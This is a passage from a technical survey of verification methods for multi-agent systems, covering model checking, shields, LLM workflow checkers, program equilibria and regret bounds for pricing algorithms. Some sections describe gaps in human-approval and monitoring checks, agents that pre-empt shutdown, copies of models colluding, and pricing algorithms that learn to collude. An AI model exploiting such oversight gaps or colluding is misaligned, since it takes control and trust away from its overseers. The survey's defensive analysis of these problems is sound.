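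If the sensors had no delay, a short calculation shows that each car would damp all small disturbances exactly when

$$k_1T^2 + 2k_2T \ge 2.$$

With $k_1 = k_2 = 0.2$ and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the left side is only 1.05. Lengthening the time gap to about 2.3 seconds would make the line of cars string-stable, but fewer cars would fit on the road.

If every car passes this test, small disturbances die out in a line of any length. They can also die out when some cars fail it, because one careful driver can damp disturbances that many others amplify. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated Sugiyama's experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circle and let the waves form. One car then began to drive at close to the average speed of the traffic, slowing only when safety required it. The waves faded, fuel use fell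 by up to 40%, and throughput rose by up to 15%. The people in the other cars had instructions to close any gap that opened, so most pairs still contained a driver who might amplify a disturbance, and the group would have failed a test that required every pair to damp disturbances.

### Which properties tend to compose

The conditions below are sufficient for local guarantees to carry over to the group. Some groups have the collective property without meeting them.

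| Collective property | When local guarantees are enough | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A total stays the same | Every interaction preserves it, and nothing else changes it | An unmodelled event changes the total |
| No two agents ever collide | Each agent can obey the rules for all its neighbours at once, whatever they do within stated limits | Duties to different neighbours conflict |
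| No group obtains a forbidden capability | Every capability has only single prerequisites, or each agent's check allows for what the others could supply | Harmless capabilities combine |
| All agents accept shutdown | The values of their actions add up, or software enforces human approval | Agents act first to pre-empt one another |
| Every agent eventually finishes | No circle of waiting can form, every step ends, and every agent gets a turn | Agents block one another, or some wait while others proceed |
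| Small disturbances die out | Each agent passes on less than it receives | Small increases multiply along the line |
| Failures are rare across the group | The failure probabilities of all the interactions have a small enough sum | Rare failures become likely somewhere |
| A given share of the group adopts a behaviour | Seldom: the answer depends on thresholds or rates across the whole population | One different member changes the outcome |

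## Verifying agents that cooperate

Agents that share a goal have no reason to cheat one another, but they can still lack a joint plan that works, get in each other's way or overwrite each other's results. An engineer can check whether the team as a whole can reach its goal, or give each agent its own rules and prove that the team is safe if every agent follows them. Tools for both approaches exist for robots and other conventional programs. For teams of language models, the tools that appeared in 2026 mostly check the software around the models.

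### What a team can bring about

Ordinary temporal logic describes what happens on every run of a system. An engineer planning a team also needs to know what the agents could achieve if they chose well. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman created alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) to express this. For a group of agents $A$, the formula $\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle\,\psi$ means that the agents in $A$ have strategies that make $\psi$ true whatever the other agents do. A strategy fixes an agent's next action for every possible history.

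Suppose two hospital robots each carry a dose of the same medicine, and the ward needs only one. Two corridors lead to the ward, and a porter's trolley always blocks one of them. At each step every robot picks a corridor or waits, and at the same moment the porter picks the corridor to block. A robot that meets the trolley has to turn back and try again. Writing F for "eventually", the formula

$$\langle\langle 1, 2 \rangle\rangle\, \mathrm{F}\, \text{delivered}$$

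is true, because the robots can take different corridors and one of them gets through. The formula $\langle\langle 1 \rangle\rangle\, \mathrm{F}\, \text{delivered}$ is false. Whatever strategy robot 1 follows, there is a run in which the porter happens to block its corridor every time while robot 2 waits. Robot 2 can't guarantee delivery alone either, so the team has an ability that neither member has.

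Robot 1 may still get through even if the formula is false. If it tossed a coin at each step and the porter could not predict the result, it would eventually get through with probability 1, but standard ATL strategies do not include coin tosses.

A model checker can evaluate the formula by working backwards:

1. Collect the states in which the medicine has arrived.
2. Add every state in which the team has a joint action that leads into the collection whatever the others do.
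3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new. The formula is true if the collection contains the starting state.

Each round adds at least one state or ends the search, so the search takes time polynomial in the size of the model. But this model lists every joint state, so ATL does not avoid state explosion.

An extended logic, $\mathrm{ATL}^*$, allows $\psi$ to combine several statements about time. Its worst case is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself can grow exponentially. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL*AS*, present the first model checker specifically for this logic. One of their examples has five servers, an attacker, and two defending programs, $D_1$ and $D_2$, that share a budget. They checked

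$$\langle\langle D_1, D_2 \rangle\rangle\, \mathrm{F}\,\mathrm{G}\, \neg\text{compromised}_1,$$

where G means "always from then on" and $\neg$ means "not". In an attack that ends after ten steps, this amounts to the server being clean at the end. The smallest budget that makes the formula true was between 10 and 14 units, depending on how the defenders turn evidence into suspicion. This result covers every move available to the attacker in the model, which no number of simulated attacks would do.

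The tool also checked whether each process waiting for a shared resource can ensure it eventually stops waiting, by getting access or giving up. With six processes, this took 21 seconds, compared with almost 17 hours for an older tool for a more general logic. That model has only 257 states, but in the attack example the tool handled more than a million states in under an hour. Formula length also limited the tool. On a model with about 1,000 states, it could check a formula with 18 nested steps but ran out of resources at 19.

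### Teammates who see different things

The tool assumes that defenders see everything that happens on the servers, which real defenders would not. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compensated by letting each defender take certain actions only once its suspicion was high enough. They had good reason to approximate, because model checking $\mathrm{ATL}^*$ is undecidable when agents see only part of the state and remember everything they have seen. Dima and Țiplea proved in 2011 that this is also true of plain ATL.

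Roughly, the difficulty is that an opponent can question two teammates separately about the run of a Turing machine. Each teammate remembers its own questions but doesn't know the other's. To be sure of never contradicting each other, they have to describe the run correctly, which they can do for ever only if the machine never halts.

The problem becomes decidable again if the teammates pool everything they see, because they then act like one agent with partial information. It is also decidable if each agent acts only on its current observation, because there are then finitely many strategies and an algorithm can try them all.

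Planning remains hard even with a limited number of steps. In 2002, Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein studied two agents that share one reward in a partly random world and see only their own observations. They proved that deciding whether some pair of plans achieves a given average reward is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution may be exponentially long. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for NEXP-complete problems, which are the hardest in this class.

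The number of plans gives some idea of why. With two possible observations and two actions at each step, a five-step plan must specify 31 actions, one for each sequence of observations the agent might have made so far. Each agent therefore has $2^{31}$, or about 2.1 billion, possible plans, and the pair has about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$. By contrast, a single controller that saw the whole state could find the best plan in time polynomial in the size of the listed model.

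This result weakens the premise that interactions among a few agents are easy to verify, since two agents are enough to produce the worst case. However, the result is about finding a plan, and once an engineer has fixed both agents' programs, an ordinary model checker can establish what the pair does without considering other programs.

### Shields for agents that learn

Engineers often let agents find a plan by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning. The agents may cause accidents while they learn, and afterwards their behaviour is hard to verify. A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions at every step, during learning and in use.

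To build a shield, an algorithm starts with all the safe states and repeatedly discards any state in which no action is certain to keep the agent within the remaining ones. For one agent, the states left at the end are those in which the ATL formula $\langle\langle \text{agent} \rangle\rangle\, \mathrm{G}\, \text{safe}$ is true. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent within these states, so the agent can learn in any way and still act safely.

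*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) builds a separate shield for each agent, because a single shield for the whole team would have to cover every combination of the agents' states. The main example is a line of ten cars, nine of which learn to follow the car ahead. Each of these nine observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Once a second it brakes, accelerates or keeps its speed. The gaps must stay above zero and below 200 metres.

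No shield for a car in the middle of the line can by itself guarantee a safe distance from the car ahead, because the car behind might hit it. After a crash both cars stand still, and the car that was hit can't keep its distance if the car ahead reverses, which this model allows. Brorholt and colleagues therefore start at the back of the line. The last car's shield guarantees that it never hits the car in front, that car's shield relies on this guarantee and gives a similar one, and so on up the line. The cars don't need to communicate once they are on the road.

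Building separate shields was much faster than building a joint one. With three cars and the full range of distances, the algorithm for a joint shield had made less than 3% progress after 12 hours. When Brorholt and colleagues cut the maximum distance to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took three seconds. For the full range, they built one shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for all nine learning cars.

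They also trained the agents one after another, so that each learned after the behaviour of the agents it depended on had settled. Shielded cars that chose random actions kept an average gap of about 80 metres, assuming one measurement a second, while the trained shielded cars kept about 29 metres. A standard learning method without shields scored better in its best run, but its cars drove very close together at some risk of a crash, whereas the shielded cars had no crashes.

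The method also worked for ten linked chemical tanks. One tank that supplies customers can't be guaranteed never to run dry unless the tanks that feed it have the same guarantee. With those guarantees in place, an algorithm built all the shields in less than a second.

People had to supply the promises, as in the earlier proofs about cars and rescue robots. Brorholt and colleagues call finding these promises an art. They also ordered the agents so that each relies only on those before it.

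### Shields that are too cautious

Separate shields can also forbid too much. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a two-agent example that can be pictured as two robots at a narrow doorway. Each robot can enter or wait, and the only unsafe combination is both entering. If each robot's shield allows only actions that are safe whatever the other does, neither may ever enter. This keeps the team safe but rules out its best option, in which robot 1 enters while robot 2 waits.

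They solve this by adding a promise that robot 2 always waits, so robot 1's shield can let robot 1 enter. If the robots had a shared clock, they could instead promise to enter on alternate steps, and both would get through. Adalat and colleagues prepare a list of such sets of promises, check each set for safety, and let a learning algorithm choose the set that gives the team the highest reward. They prove that this method finds the best safe behaviour if the list contains a set that permits it.

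Unlike Brorholt and colleagues, they allow promises that depend on each other in a circle. This is sound because they check all the promises together and consider only safety properties. The agents still act independently once they are running, but the check covers states of the whole environment, so it loses some of the computational savings of separate shields.

### Checking the workflow around a language model

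A shield needs a model of what each action does, and engineers seldom have one for an agent that writes free text. They do have the program that runs the team. Many such programs contain a workflow graph, whose nodes are steps such as calling a model, using a tool or asking a person for approval, and whose arrows show which steps may follow each one. The language model's output may determine which arrow the team follows, but it can't add an arrow unless the software allows it.

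Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, use this to check a team without running it. Their tool extracts the graph from any of four popular agent frameworks and considers every path, assuming the models could produce any output. In one example, a team sorts incoming emails and drafts replies, but the developer has forgotten to connect the drafting step to the sending step for ordinary emails. The tool reports the path that leads to the dead end, whereas a test finds the fault only if somebody sends an ordinary email.

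To check that a person approves every use of a sensitive tool, the checker deletes all the approval steps from the graph and looks for a path from the start to the sensitive tool. Any path it finds reaches the tool without human approval. This search takes time proportional to the size of the graph, and the structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 steps.

Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows that they had written themselves, some with deliberate faults. It found that five had structural faults and ten had no human approval step. The test showed that the tool works on known faults, but it didn't measure how common those faults are in practice. In one framework, the tool recognises approval steps by the word "human" in their names, so a badly chosen name could cause a false alarm or hide a real gap.

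The tool can also check rules about order, such as "after drafting an email, get a human review". Xavier and colleagues define this type of rule so that it fails only if a second draft follows the first without a review in between. A workflow that drafts one email, sends it without review and stops would pass. Another of their sample rules requires approval after software goes live, although an engineer would presumably want it before. A correct proof that a workflow follows such rules may therefore not guarantee what the user cares about.

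Treating a team as one graph can also miss sequences of actions when agents work at the same time. In the definitions behind the tool, a run is a single path. If one agent deletes files on one branch while another sends emails on a parallel branch, no single path contains both actions. The team could therefore pass a check for the rule against deleting a file and then sending an email, even though it can do both in that order. This matters less for teams whose agents take turns.

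### Checking what the agents did

*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) also treats the language model as a source of arbitrary outputs inside a finite-state machine. It provides 23 rule templates in temporal logic, covering an agent's memory, tools and interactions with people. One template forbids sending an email after a deletion. If one agent makes the deletion and another then sends the email, each agent's own record satisfies the rule, so an engineer has to check a record that combines both agents' actions in the order they happened.

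Fang tested several versions on 15 scenarios that he had constructed, using an agent built on GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model:

| Method | Violations missed, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Check the full record after the run | 2 |
| Check simple conditions before and after each action | 3 |
| Hand-written rules without temporal logic, during the run | 8 |
| Split the agent into four parts and combine their guarantees | 11 |
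| Temporal-logic monitor during the run | 14 |

The most successful method examined runs that had already ended, so it could find a violation but not prevent it. It also does not prove how the agent will behave in every possible run. It beat simple conditions by one scenario, a difference that Fang reports is not statistically significant.

The poor result for combined guarantees is weak evidence against local verification. Fang wrote the guarantees by hand for the parts of a single agent, and dividing the agent differently might have given a better result. Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias. The monitor's failure is easier to explain, because the monitor checked only a limited number of steps ahead and most of the violations it missed in the harder scenarios took longer to develop.

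### Agents that work from old information

Cooperating agents can also fail by using shared information that has since changed. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives the example of a team of agents that books a trip. The flight agent reads that the customer leaves on 14 June. While it spends several seconds writing a booking request, another agent changes the date to 21 June. The flight agent then books the old date, although no part of the software has malfunctioned.

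Khan describes each operation as reading, generating and writing. Operation $i$ has a "stale generation" fault if, after it reads an item and before it writes its result, another operation $j$ changes that item to a value different from the one $i$ read. The definition involves only two operations, so a program can find such faults by comparing pairs of operations, however many agents share the record.

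He defines three similar faults. An agent may choose a tool that is no longer available when it acts, it may build on a plan that another agent later withdraws, or its actions may take effect in the wrong order. A model checker produced an example of each of the four faults with only two agents and at most four operations, so an interaction-level check is enough to expose them.

Khan used a program verifier to prove that his detectors find all the faults that fit the definitions and no others. He also proved that two methods prevent stale generation. One locks the shared items while an agent is generating, which makes other agents wait. The other lets all agents continue, but before an agent's result is written, it checks whether anything that agent read has changed and, if so, discards the result. Giving each agent a consistent snapshot of the record at the start isn't enough, because the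 snapshot can go out of date while the agent is generating.

In tests with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three kinds of task. Khan designed the 1% and 100% tasks to produce those results, so the figures don't show how common the fault is in practice. Locking cost up to 1.6 times as much with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking before writing cost much less, adding about 8% to the tokens used on one task.

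A separate method tracks which results depend on which plans. In live tests with three families of models, supervising agents withdrew their plans in 0%, 15.5% and 44.5% of sessions. The method prevented other agents from building on a withdrawn plan in all 120 sessions where this could have happened.

The formal results assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input. Real models often don't, and Khan acknowledges that an agent with the new information might have written the same thing anyway. The detector can show that the date changed, but not that the change would have affected the agent's decision.

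### Proofs that leave the model out

A proof about a workflow can hold no matter what the language model writes, like the proof about a lift program that accepts only two commands. If every path to the payment tool requires human approval, that remains true when the company installs a new model, a hacker manipulates the model, or several copies collude.

Such a proof establishes very little about the content of the work. If a workflow requires a reviewing agent to approve each piece of code before release, a checker can prove that the review always takes place, but a reviewer that approves everything satisfies the rule. One of Fang's templates forbids deceptive replies to people. Its logic is simple, but checking the workflow can't determine whether a given reply is deceptive, so a person or another system has to decide.

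Engineers can sometimes have conventional software check part of the content. For example, they can require code to pass a set of tests before release, and prove that no code reaches users without passing. The guarantee is only as good as the tests, but it doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgement. This is much harder for advice to a patient or a summary of a long document.

The wider evidence supports only modest claims. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 use methods that check plans before the agent acts, but most of these methods need a finite workflow fixed in advance. Eight use methods that work while the agent is running, and their guarantees cover only single steps or short periods. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest of four grades for certainty.

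The gap is wider for teams. Agentproof merges the agents into one graph, and AgentVerify's combined guarantees cover the parts of a single agent, so neither provides a general rule for combining separately verified agents into a verified team. Fang notes that methods for single agents do not naturally extend to several unpredictable models that share resources. Researchers have so far made little use of strategic logics in this work. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) calls $\mathrm{ATL}^*$ the dominant specification language for multi-agent verification tools, but found no work that used such verification to check whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. The paper's own system checks individual messages as they arrive.

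### Agents that read each other's code

In all these methods, an engineer inspects the agents or their software from outside. The agents could also inspect one another, which may allow them to cooperate when their goals only partly agree. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better for each agent whatever the other does, so two agents that choose independently both defect.

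The result changes if each agent is a program that can read the other's code before choosing. Consider the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". If both owners submit it, each gets 2. If one owner submits anything else, the other's program defects and the owner who switched gets at most 1. Submitting this program is therefore an equilibrium, since neither owner gains by switching while the other doesn't. Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004. He proved that such equilibria can sustain any outcome that gives each owner at least as much as they could secure against opponents trying to minimize their payoff.

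Exact matching also works for three or more players. Each program checks that all the others are identical to it, and if one differs, the rest punish its owner. But any difference ends cooperation, even an extra space that doesn't change what the program does.

In 2014, Barasz and colleagues proposed programs that look for a proof of cooperation instead of an exact match. Their argument for two agents extends to any number. Let $C$ be the statement that all the agents cooperate, and suppose each agent cooperates if and only if it finds a proof of $C$. One can prove from the agents' code that if $C$ is provable, then $C$ is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that any suitable proof system that proves this also proves $C$. The agents find the proof, and all cooperate. If one agent always defects, $C$ is false, so a reliable proof system never proves it and the others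 defect too.

Unlike agents that each wait for another to act first, these agents can prove what everyone will do before anyone acts. Each agent needs to examine only one other. If the agents form a ring and each cooperates if and only if it can prove that the next one will, the same theorem implies that they all cooperate. The argument assumes unlimited time to search for proofs, but Andrew Critch later proved a version for two agents with limited time.

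Simulation is a more practical alternative for two agents. In a method Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019, a program cooperates immediately with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that action. The other program may start another simulation, but with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the chain ends after 20 calls on average.

With three agents, every call that doesn't stop has to simulate two others, so the number of calls tends to grow. The probability $q$ that the process ever ends is the smaller solution of

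$$q = \varepsilon + (1 - \varepsilon)q^2,$$

which is $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, or about 5%. If the programs share a source of random numbers, all the calls at the same depth can stop together, and the process ends with probability 1. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2024 that simulating programs with shared randomness can achieve the full range of outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem for any number of players, and that without it they cannot.

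For a language-model agent, the code includes billions of numerical weights, and nobody can yet prove from them that the agent will cooperate. Checking whether two agents match exactly is more realistic. Two copies of a model with the same instructions could compare digital fingerprints of their files, and a short conventional program on each side could carry out the decision. Each side would still need evidence that the other is running the files it has shown.

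## Verifying agents that compete

Agents that work for rival owners follow a common plan only while it suits them. Guarding against everything a rival might do is often too pessimistic. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose first priority is to avoid deaths. If every other driver might conspire to kill the passenger, the best strategy is to keep the car locked in a garage.

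Two methods make milder assumptions. Rational verification checks the whole system, but only on the runs that self-interested agents would produce. Regret bounds use how well each agent chose, given what the others did, to set limits on the joint outcome.

### Runs that self-interested agents would produce

Michael Wooldridge, Julian Gutierrez and colleagues developed rational verification. In *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020), Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues give each agent a goal in temporal logic. The agents are in equilibrium if no agent that misses its goal could achieve it by changing only its own strategy. The verifier then checks whether a property holds in some equilibrium or in all of them. ATL formulas, by contrast, describe what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do.

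Suppose two delivery robots from rival firms meet at a doorway that is wide enough for one. At each step, a robot that is still outside either enters or waits. A robot that enters alone gets through, but if both enter together they jam the doorway for good. Each firm wants its own robot to get through eventually, and the hospital wants the doorway never to jam:

$$\gamma_1 = \mathrm{F}\,\text{through}_1, \qquad \gamma_2 = \mathrm{F}\,\text{through}_2, \qquad \varphi = \mathrm{G}\,\neg\text{jam}.$$

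An ordinary model checker reports that $\varphi$ can fail, because both robots might enter at the first step. But this is not an equilibrium, since either robot would gain by waiting one step to let the other through and then entering alone. Both robots waiting for ever is not an equilibrium either, because each would gain by entering. In every equilibrium, both robots get through and the doorway never jams.

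The answer changes if each firm cares only about getting through first. If robot 1 enters immediately and robot 2 waits, they are in equilibrium, because robot 2 cannot be first whatever it does. But they are also in equilibrium if both enter immediately. Neither gets through first, but a robot that waited instead would only let the other win. The property therefore holds in some equilibria but not all. It would hold in all if each firm would also rather lose than have a jam, but a goal that an agent either achieves or misses cannot express that preference.

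### What the tools can handle

Gutierrez and colleagues built a tool called EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment), which searches for equilibria in four steps:

1. Turn each goal into an automaton, a finite-state program that tracks progress towards the goal, and add it to the model.
2. Choose a set of agents to be the winners. For each of the other agents, keep only the states and moves from which the rest could together stop it from achieving its goal.
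3. Search what remains for a run on which every winner achieves its goal.
4. Repeat for every other possible set of winners.

The second step relies on threats, because a losing agent has no reason to leave the run if the others would respond by blocking it. To check whether a property holds in every equilibrium, the tool looks for an equilibrium run that violates it.

The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time is doubly exponential. The first step takes most of this time, because the number of states in a goal's automaton can be doubly exponential in the goal's length. Limiting the system to two agents does not improve the worst case. With three or more agents that see only part of the state, the problem is undecidable. Simpler goals make the problem easier. According to *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022), deciding whether some equilibrium has a temporal-logic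 property is only PSPACE-complete if each agent's goal is to maximise its long-run average reward.

In one test, servers alternated between serving clients and exchanging updates, and each server's goal was to keep exchanging updates forever. EVE confirmed that in every equilibrium some server is available to clients again and again. This took 26 seconds for five servers and 336 seconds for six, but with seven the tool reached its two-hour limit. Two other tools timed out with five servers. EVE took about 12 minutes to check a voting protocol with eight agents and a simpler structure.

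Unlike EVE, PRISM-games, an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM, can model chance. Version 3.0, from 2020, covers agents that move simultaneously and computes probabilities and expected rewards. To find equilibria, it divides the agents into two coalitions and searches for an equilibrium with the highest total payoff, so its result may be better than the outcome the agents actually reach.

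### Agents that miss the equilibrium

A property proved for every equilibrium is guaranteed only if the agents reach one. In the first version of the doorway game, it is a safe equilibrium for either robot to go first while the other waits a step. If each firm programs its robot for the equilibrium in which that robot goes first, the robots follow strategies from different equilibria, enter at the same time and jam the doorway.

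A weaker assumption is that each agent acts rationally given its beliefs, and that all of them know this, know that the others know it, and so on. *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games* (2024) defines verification problems using this assumption. The doorway is then no longer safe, because each robot may reasonably expect the other to wait. This result is less reassuring but more useful to an engineer who cannot coordinate the firms.

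"Every equilibrium is safe" is also true when no equilibrium exists. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* describes a game in which one player always receives 0 but is formally guaranteed more than 1. The other players have no subgame-perfect equilibrium (strategies that remain in equilibrium after every possible history), so no rational response contradicts the guarantee. The paper proposes letting each player fall short of its best result by the smallest amount for which such strategies exist, and checking those near-rational responses. For ordinary equilibria, a simpler precaution is to use EVE to confirm that at least one exists.

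### From each agent's regret to the group's total

Regret avoids the assumption that agents reach an equilibrium. Suppose delivery robots choose routes through a warehouse every day for $T$ days. Let $s^t$ be the routes that all the robots take on day $t$, let $s^t_{-i}$ be the routes of all except robot $i$, and let $C_i$ be robot $i$'s travel time. Its external regret is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_i(s^t) - \min_a \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_i(a, s^t_{-i}),$$

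which is the average time it would have saved by always taking the best single route $a$, with the other robots' routes unchanged. An agent has "no regret" if this average is zero or falls towards zero as $T$ grows.

Standard learning algorithms guarantee this whatever the other agents do. With two routes and 10,000 days, one such algorithm keeps expected regret below 0.6% of the longest possible travel time. An engineer can therefore establish the guarantee for one robot's program without knowing anything about the other robots.

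In 2009 the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden showed how such guarantees combine. Let $C(s)$ be the total travel time of all the robots, and let $s^*$ be the plan that minimises it. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth, with $\mu < 1$, if for every set of routes $s$

$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).$$

The left side adds up what each robot's time would be if it alone switched to its route in the best plan. The bound follows in three steps:

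1. Robot $i$'s average time is at most $r_i$ more than it would have been if the robot had always taken $s_i^*$.
2. Adding this up over all robots and applying smoothness to each day gives $\bar{C} \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, \bar{C} + \sum_i r_i$, where $\bar{C}$ is the average total time.
3. Rearranging gives

$$\bar{C} \le \frac{\lambda\, C(s^*) + \sum_i r_i}{1 - \mu}.$$

In a congestion game with linear delays, an aisle $e$ that $x$ robots use takes each of them $a_e x + b_e$ minutes, where $a_e$ and $b_e$ are not negative. Let $x_e$ robots use the aisle now and $y_e$ in the best plan. A robot that switches to its route in the best plan finds at most $x_e + 1$ robots in the aisle, including itself. The left side of the smoothness condition is therefore at most

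$$\sum_e y_e\,[a_e(x_e + 1) + b_e].$$

For whole numbers $x$ and $y$ that are not negative,

$$y(x+1) \le \tfrac{5}{3}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}x^2.$$

This is clear for $y = 0$. For $y = 1$, the right side exceeds the left by $(x-1)(x-2)/3$, which is never negative for a whole number. For $y \ge 2$, it exceeds it by at least $y(11y/12 - 1)$, which is positive. Multiplying the inequality by $a_e$, adding the terms with $b_e$ and summing over the aisles shows that the game is smooth with $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$. Hence

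$$\bar{C} \le \tfrac{5}{2}\, C(s^*) + \tfrac{3}{2}\sum_i r_i.$$

If no robot has any regret, the average total time is at most 2.5 times the best possible, for any number of robots and any layout.

### Three robots on the wrong routes

Three robots are enough to reach the limit of 2.5. Each aisle takes as many minutes as there are robots using it, and each robot has two routes:

| Robot | Short route | Long route |
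|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A3, A1, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all three take their short routes, each needs two minutes. If all three take their long routes, each shares two aisles with one other robot and has the third to itself, which takes $2 + 2 + 1 = 5$ minutes. A robot that switched to its short route would share its A aisle with two others and its B aisle with one, which would also take $3 + 2 = 5$ minutes, so the robots can stay on the long routes forever with no regret.

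Testing the robots in pairs would miss this. With only robots 1 and 2 in the warehouse, robot 1 does better on its short route whatever robot 2 does, and robot 2 then does better on its short route too. The other pairs behave the same way. The smoothness bound still covers the trio, because it limits the damage in groups of any size.

The bound limits only the average total time. One robot may wait much longer than the others, and a low total does not rule out a collision. The bound also weakens when delays grow more sharply as aisles fill, rising from 2.5 to about 9.6 if delays grow with the square of the number of robots.

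### Prices and two kinds of regret

A similar bound on total benefit would do little to limit prices. If customers buy at any price up to some limit, charging them more within that limit moves money from buyers to sellers without changing the total, so a regulator who wants low prices needs a different guarantee.

Concern about pricing algorithms grew after a 2020 simulation study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024), the simulated sellers used Q-learning, a common form of trial-and-error learning, and aimed only to maximise their own profits. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one seller cut its price, the other did too, and both then slowly raised their prices again. Den Boer and colleagues later re-examined the algorithm and concluded that the simulations were not enough to show that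 such programs systematically learn to collude. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that high prices set by algorithms that never communicate are generally lawful in the United States.

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose auditing each seller's data for a stricter kind of regret, which they call calibrated regret and others call swap regret. Let $p^t$ be the seller's price in round $t$ and $u^t(p)$ the profit it would have made at price $p$, with its rivals' prices unchanged. Its swap regret is

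$$\max_\sigma \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u^t(\sigma(p^t)) - u^t(p^t)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is any rule that replaces each price with another, such as "charge £9 whenever you charged £10". External regret allows only one replacement price for all rounds.

Sellers can have no external regret and still charge well above equilibrium prices. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and one buyer per round will pay up to £10. Prices are in whole pounds, the cheaper seller gets the sale, and equal prices split it. In equilibrium, both sellers charge £1 or both charge £2. Suppose they instead repeat a cycle in which both charge £10, then £4, then £4. Each earns an average of £3 a round, and buyers pay an average of £6. If one seller had always charged £9, it would also have averaged £3, because it would have made a sale only every third round. Always charging £3 would have earned the same, and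 no other fixed price does better, so neither seller has any external regret. But if one seller had charged £9 whenever it charged £10, and £3 whenever it charged £4, it would have averaged £5 a round, so its swap regret is £2 a round.

If neither seller has any swap regret, neither ever charges more than £2. Suppose the highest price either seller uses, $p$, is at least £3. A seller that charges $p$ makes a sale only when its rival charges $p$ too. If that sometimes happens, the seller would have earned more by charging $p - 1$ each time it charged $p$, because it would have won the whole sale instead of half. If it never happens, the seller earns nothing at $p$ and would have earned something at £1. In both cases the seller has swap regret. The same argument works for any number of sellers, so checking each seller's record separately does guarantee a competitive market here.

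### One seller without regret is not enough

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market with two sellers, only one of which is sure to have no regret. This seller, the learner, can use any algorithm without external regret, which includes every algorithm without swap regret. The other seller, the optimiser, looks for the prices that earn it the most against that algorithm. Prices end up near the monopoly level even if the optimiser draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts to the learner, and so cannot threaten it.

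For example, suppose sellers can charge any price up to £10, and the optimiser draws its price at random so that, for every $q$ between £3.68 and £10, the chance that it charges at least $q$ is $3.68/q$. Any fixed price in that range earns the learner about £3.68 a round, because a higher price wins proportionally less often. A slight change to the distribution makes the learner prefer a price just below £10. The optimiser then charges less than the learner in about 63% of rounds and also earns about £3.68 a round. Buyers pay £7.36 on average, or 74% of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically that the sellers can collect at least this share, but proved the result only for a smaller share.

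The optimiser has high regret. The learner almost always charges nearly £10, so in hindsight the optimiser could have undercut it every time and earned nearly £10 a round. But the learner would have lowered its price in response. Regret doesn't account for this because it is calculated with the learner's past prices held fixed.

The two results therefore do not conflict. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, point out that their audit would catch the optimiser. They also strengthen the case against auditing external regret. In their example, one seller manipulates another that uses a mean-based learning algorithm, a common type that favours prices that have earned more so far. Prices stay high in a substantial share of rounds, although neither seller has external regret.

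| First seller | Second seller | Prices | Result from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap regret | No swap regret | Competitive | Hartline and colleagues, 2024 |
| No external regret | No external regret | Can stay high | Hartline and colleagues, 2025 |
| Mean-based, no external regret | Mean-based, no external regret | Competitive, in the simplest market model | Arunachaleswaran and colleagues |
| No external or swap regret | Optimises against the first | Near monopoly level | Arunachaleswaran and colleagues |

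Prices can also approach the competitive level as the number of sellers grows. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) cites a result by Nadav and Piliouras that this happens if no seller has external regret.

Researchers disagree about whether the optimiser has done anything wrong. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for schemes that punish price cuts, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition may need to be wider. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites Hartline's different view that some high prices are one seller's non-competitive behaviour rather than collusion. The guarantee requires every seller to be without regret, so a verifier would need to check them all. One such seller cannot keep a market competitive on its own, unlike in traffic, where one steady car can calm a line of drivers who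 overreact.

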